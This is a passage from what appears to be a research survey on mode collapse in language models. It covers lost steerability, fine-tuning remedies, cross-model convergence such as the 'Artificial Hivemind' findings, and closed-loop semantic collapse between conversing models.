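The researchers then asked whether the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, or could tell but didn't comply. They showed the models the same questions and descriptions but asked only which answer expressed the described view. A model passed a question if it was right for both sides. Scores on this test fell at about the same rate as steerability, and models rarely followed the steering prompt on questions they failed. Recognition without compliance was less common.

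A model that fails this test may still understand the opposing view. In the final Llama-3.1 models, both recognition and steerability were near zero. A model that guessed separately for each side would pass about a quarter of the questions, so a score near zero means the model chose the same option whichever view the prompt described. Thousands of updates on similar multiple-choice questions could have taught it to pick the trained option automatically. The written arguments for the other side also suggest that some understanding remained after the multiple-choice ability was lost.

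Further training restored much of what the models had lost. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned the final Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides and no steering prompts. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on held-out questions. The models largely kept the default they had learned, so they could express the other view on request but generally didn't do so unprompted.

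Such a quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had blocked access to the ability more than erased it. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may have carried over from one task to the other because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. The experiment also doesn't show how quickly a model that never had the ability could learn to follow these prompts.

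This is stronger evidence against Christiano's defence than a narrow default alone would be, because the models failed to adapt even when the user's wishes were explicit. However, the training was deliberately extreme, whereas real post-training combines many aims, so the experiment doesn't show how much steerability commercial models have lost.

To address the default itself, Dierking and colleagues use the stance-distribution matching method described earlier, which adds a second penalty for departing from a chosen mix of perspectives. If λ is that penalty's weight, r(s) is the share of perspective s under ordinary RLHF and t(s) is its target share, the optimum is:

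p(s) ∝ r(s)^(β/(β+λ)) × t(s)^(λ/(β+λ))

In the earlier example of a 60/40 vote with β = 0.1 and an even reference model, ordinary RLHF gave the majority's answer 98% of the time. With an even target, λ = 0.1 lowers this to 88%, and λ = 0.9 lowers it to exactly 60%. In practice, the method pools answers from many prompts before comparing them with the target, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, with no variety on any single question.

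### Training remedies as tests of cause

A remedy that changes one part of training can show whether that part contributes to mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues' MARA tested the role of the training objective in this way by changing the rewards. Two other remedies test whether narrow fine-tuning data is responsible for the collapse.

If the data caused the collapse, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on varied data should restore variety without a new loss function. The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues fit this prediction, and the improvement also held when they compared the models with people whose answers were left out of training.

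In their programming test, the researchers compared solutions by how many edits it takes to turn one program's structure into another's. The lowest ratio was 0.74, and the only two models that started out more varied than people were both Qwen models. For those two, moving towards the human level meant losing variety that wasn't worth keeping if human diversity is the standard.

These experiments don't show what originally reduced the models' variety. All four models had already completed post-training, and human data could repair the loss whether preference training or SFT had caused it. The models may also have learned their new variety from the human answers instead of regaining what their base versions had.

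Springer and colleagues used a different approach, which keeps narrow fine-tuning data from changing the model's choice of subject. They treat a response as the result of two choices, what it is about (z) and how to write it (y):

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Suppose a base model sets its stories equally often at sea, in a city and in a desert, and 90% of the fine-tuning stories take place in a city. Ordinary SFT teaches the model to write better stories, but also to set 90% of them in a city. The new method aims to improve the stories without changing how often each setting appears.

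The researchers did this with short tags for features such as topic, location and characters. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters on documents with tags before each passage, so the models learned to predict tags as well as text. During fine-tuning, the example answers also had tags, but the loss ignored nearly all of them. Fine-tuning therefore changed how the models wrote about a given subject without directly teaching them which subjects to choose. When answering a user, the model first writes its own tags and then a response that matches them.

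The table gives the entropy of story features.

| Training | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with standard pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Tags in pretraining and fine-tuning | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, but no tags when answering | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model at the largest size, but only 73% and 56% at the two smaller sizes. Average accuracy on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge was almost the same as with ordinary SFT, at 62.3% and 62.4% for the largest models. Losing much of that variety was therefore unnecessary for better benchmark scores, at least in models this small.

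The story measure may favour the method somewhat, because the measure counts some of the features that the tags describe, and the same language model wrote the tags and labelled the stories. But on three sets of chat prompts, the method also increased embedding diversity, which doesn't depend on those labels.

Springer and colleagues tested the cause more directly by fine-tuning 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the output followed the variety in the data. With tags, topic variety depended much less on the data, and in a similar test, the variety of personas hardly depended on the data at all. Because the sets were about the same size, the narrower output under ordinary SFT must have come from the narrower data.

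This also explains why more training data had opposite effects in the two projects. More fine-tuning examples made Springer and colleagues' models less varied under ordinary SFT, whereas more survey answers brought Skobelev and colleagues' models closer to human variety. In both cases the models came to resemble their data more closely. Springer and colleagues used the Tülu 3 instruction data, which has a narrower range of content than the pretraining text, while Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many different people.

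The tags helped much less when models hadn't seen them in pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, adding them only in fine-tuning gave an entropy of 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. Springer and colleagues infer that post-training alone can't recover this kind of anchoring. Their result applies to this method, which relies on the model already knowing how to write varied tags, and doesn't rule out recovering variety in an existing model by other means. To use the full method, developers would have to repeat pretraining.

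## Why models from different companies give the same answers

Explaining why each model's answers become less varied doesn't explain why models from different companies settle on the same answers. Suppose two companies' base models call time either a river or a thief, and post-training sharpens both models by raising these probabilities to the tenth power and renormalizing. If both base models choose the river 55% of the time, each post-trained model chooses it 88% of the time, and the chance that their answers match rises from about 50% to 79%. But if the second base model instead chooses the thief 55% of the time, the chance of a match falls from about 50% to 21%.

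Sharpening therefore increases agreement only if the models already favor the same answer. Chance drift during training doesn't explain agreement either, since some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs started from the same model and drifted to different numbers. The companies must share something that makes their models favor the same answer, although a slight preference would be enough.

### The Artificial Hivemind

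The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They filtered WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, down to 26,070 open-ended requests and called the result Infinity-Chat. For each of 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

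When one model answered the same request fifty times, its answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were often nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of iPhone cases shared the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models wrote the same motto for a social media page, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the match is less surprising.

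The paper's main example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues later labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 open models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The river is the dominant idea, as the plot suggests, but the other answers are scattered among rare ideas instead of forming a second cluster. Time is also an extreme case because, of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, it produced the least variety within individual models.

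Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if each model's answers formed a separate cluster, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the choice of model made no difference. The models' answers therefore overlap, but the models are far from interchangeable. The average similarity scores also need to be read with caution, because even answers that express different ideas score about 0.7 when they respond to the same prompt.

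### Model stories and human stories

Agreement between models would be less remarkable if people agreed just as much, but the Hivemind study includes no human answers to the same requests. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) makes that comparison for fiction. The study used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. Judges were given a reference story and two others from the same prompt, and chose which of the two had the closer narrative. Human annotators judged 100 of these comparisons. An automated method, which agreed with the annotators 82% of the time, judged all 53,240.

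When a model wrote the reference story, a human story was closer to it than another model's story in only 9.2% to 16.8% of comparisons. Even when a person wrote the reference, another person's story was closer than a model's in only 30.8% of comparisons, so people's stories resembled the models' stories more than they resembled each other.

We would expect this if the models write something close to an average story. When points are scattered around a centre, the squared distance between two of them is on average twice the squared distance from a point to the centre. A story near the centre would therefore usually be closer to a given story than another story picked at random. Thennal D K and Hatzel also conclude that the leading models converge on a generic "mean" narrative. If each company's model moved towards the middle of similar human writing, the models would produce similar stories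 without any contact between the companies.

The prompt can also make stories alike. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, compared 51,240 stories by five companies' models on 213 features of plot, character and narration. Two models' stories for the same prompt were 41% closer than their stories for different prompts with similar content. The figure barely changed when Payam excluded the features most closely related to each prompt, but only about two features were excluded per prompt. The study had no human stories for comparison, so much of the 41% could come from details that the prompt imposes on any writer.

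*Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between different model families' retellings of proverbs, even across languages, but a proverb has a more or less fixed meaning, so most competent retellings should be similar.

### What the companies might share

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest shared data pipelines or contamination with synthetic text, but say that companies' secrecy about training makes it hard to tell. Four possible causes make different predictions:

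| Shared influence | Where agreement should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | In the base models | Pretraining on different text |
| Other models' outputs | Mainly at SFT, and most strongly between a model and its teacher | Examples from unrelated authors |
| Preference datasets | At DPO or RLHF | Separate preference data |
| Rating guidelines | At DPO or RLHF, even with separate data | Different instructions to raters |

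Pretraining text is the proposed cause with the most direct experimental support, because Fortier and colleagues found that base models already favour certain metaphors before any fine-tuning. If companies train on much of the same web text, their base models could easily favour the same ones. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river metaphor goes back to Heraclitus, so models that use it may be reproducing a human habit.

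However, reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured different values, which suggests that base models from different companies don't always have the same biases. Hamilton and Mimno also found lighthouses and characters named Elias in stories from several companies' models. Their frequency in pretraining data doesn't easily explain this, and they are more common in preference data.

Some models, such as Olmo 3, are trained on other models' outputs. Models trained on outputs from the same model should become more alike, because ordinary fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model's own outputs narrow. But nobody outside the companies can measure how much this contributes to agreement between commercial models.

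The story comparison provides only weak evidence about the cause. The small Olmo 3 models had noticeably low similarity to the other models, even though they had learned from other companies' outputs. Their size may be the reason. Stories from different Olmo checkpoints were almost as similar as stories from the same checkpoint, but the three checkpoints shared both pretraining and SFT, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

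The idea that shared preference data leads models to give the same answers is mostly conjecture. Qiu and colleagues found that answers from corresponding Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models were closer in meaning after DPO than after SFT, which fits this explanation. But the Allen Institute developed both families, so the finding may not apply to companies that collect their own preference data.

Similar rating guidelines may also explain why models give the same answers, but this has not been tested. Raters at two companies could reward the same kind of answer because they follow similar instructions or share a typicality bias, even if the companies never exchange data. Jiang and colleagues provide some related evidence from 750 answers, each rated by 25 people. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model that scores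 one of these answers above the others could push a language model towards it.

This test has two limitations. First, correlations usually fall when the items being compared are closer in quality, so some of the drop would occur even with a good reward model. Second, for reward models to make different companies' models converge, they would have to give the highest score to the same answer among equally good ones. Comparing their scores with human ratings doesn't show whether they do.

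### Models in a closed loop

The companies' models also all write one token at a time. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied what this does over long conversations. They had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds without a set topic, outside information or retraining. They ran this three times for each of five models.

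The models kept adding new words, but their conversations soon stopped moving further in meaning from where they started. The last 500 rounds had an average cosine distance of 0.19 from the first ten. Reddit discussions on matched topics, cut to the same length, moved an average of 0.14 further than the models' conversations did.

Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, though much of the evidence shows a plateau rather than a decline. A Vendi score rescaled to a maximum of 1 fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds, while the human discussions scored 0.31 higher than the models'. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, but they suggest most of the narrowness was there from the start.

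The researchers then tried 13 interventions, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the temperature, prompts and memory, mixed models from different families, used versions that refused less often, added random text and trained a model to be more diverse. None reliably widened the range of meaning. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 about 36 times as many distinct words, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, probably because the text had become uniformly incoherent. The diversity training made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. The study had three runs per condition, so it could have missed moderate improvements.

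Kong and colleagues suggest that autoregressive generation itself contributes to the narrowing. Each message becomes part of the input for the next, so a pattern that appears often is likely to be copied again. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found that some of the internal components that copy earlier sequences became more active as the conversation continued. Neither reducing the model's tendency to agree with others nor using versions with fewer refusals prevented the narrowing. But those versions had still been fine-tuned, so post-training as a whole could play a part. Yang and colleagues' results give some independent support for the autoregressive explanation, since base models also had fewer likely continuations as a reply grew longer.

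This drift is probably different from repeated answers to one prompt. In the Hivemind test, models wrote every answer from the same short request, with no earlier answers to copy. Feedback from earlier text therefore can't explain why so many answers opened with a river, although it could keep a model using the river for the rest of a long reply.

The closed loop also didn't make the models' language converge. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna drifted towards collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 drifted towards individualist language. A classifier could still identify which model had written the text late in a conversation. A single model given its own output also reached a plateau, so the effect doesn't require several models to interact.

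Interaction between models may also have an effect. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* links narrower idea generation partly to authority among the agents. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, study whether conversations settle into stable behaviours whatever the topic. If different companies' models settled into the same behaviours, that would be more directly relevant to why their answers agree.

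Showing models each other's work doesn't seem to make them diverge much either. In one test, Thennal D K and Hatzel gave each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and told it to write something as different as possible. The models' stories still resembled each other more than they resembled human stories.

### Whether newer models are narrower

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found that newer models make more varied factual claims than older ones. The reverse might be expected if companies increasingly train on text from other models. They tested 27 models from four families, released between late 2022 and 2025. They used 200 prompts for each of 155 topics, split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then used these groups to calculate an effective number of claims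 per topic.

Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 improved the most. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. Even GPT-5, whose claims were the most varied of any model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 web pages from a Google search.

Qiu and colleagues found that newer models had become more repetitive on most measures, but their study repeated each prompt word for word. Wright and colleagues varied the wording and the type of text requested, so a model could score well on variety by responding differently to different prompts. They also measured each model separately, so two models could both make more varied claims over time and still make the same claims as each other.

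Another of their results does suggest a common source. For topics about particular countries, they compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. English Wikipedia was significantly better represented for five of the eight countries, and the local-language version for none. This fits the idea that models learn from much of the same English text, but the prompts were also in English, which could have favoured English sources.

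### Experiments that could separate the causes

As a first test, which requires no training, researchers could give open base models from different companies the same prompts, with enough context to produce coherent answers, and compare the answers each model gives most often. The test should include models whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, since later web text may contain other models' writing. If these older models already tend to give the same answers, neither shared preference data nor training on other models' outputs is needed to explain that initial tendency.

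To compare the effects of pretraining and preference training, researchers could take two base models pretrained on different text and train each one separately on two preference datasets with no raters, prompts or answers in common. Of the four resulting models, those with the same base should agree most if pretraining matters more, and those trained on the same dataset should agree most if preference data matters more. Any supervised fine-tuning beforehand should use human-written answers, so that the models don't agree just because they learned from the same teacher model.

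Separate datasets could still have the same bias if their raters followed similar guidelines. To test this, researchers could ask two groups to rate the same answers to the same prompts, instructing one group to reward conventional answers and the other to reward unusual ones. If guidelines cause convergence, models trained on the two sets of ratings should diverge in their answers.

The effect of training on another model's outputs would be easiest to trace with an arbitrary habit. Researchers could train a teacher model to give its heroes the same invented name, then fine-tune students from several companies' base models on its stories. If the students started using the name in response to unrelated prompts, the teacher would be the only plausible source. Researchers could also vary the share of the teacher's stories in the training data to find the smallest share that makes the students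 agree.
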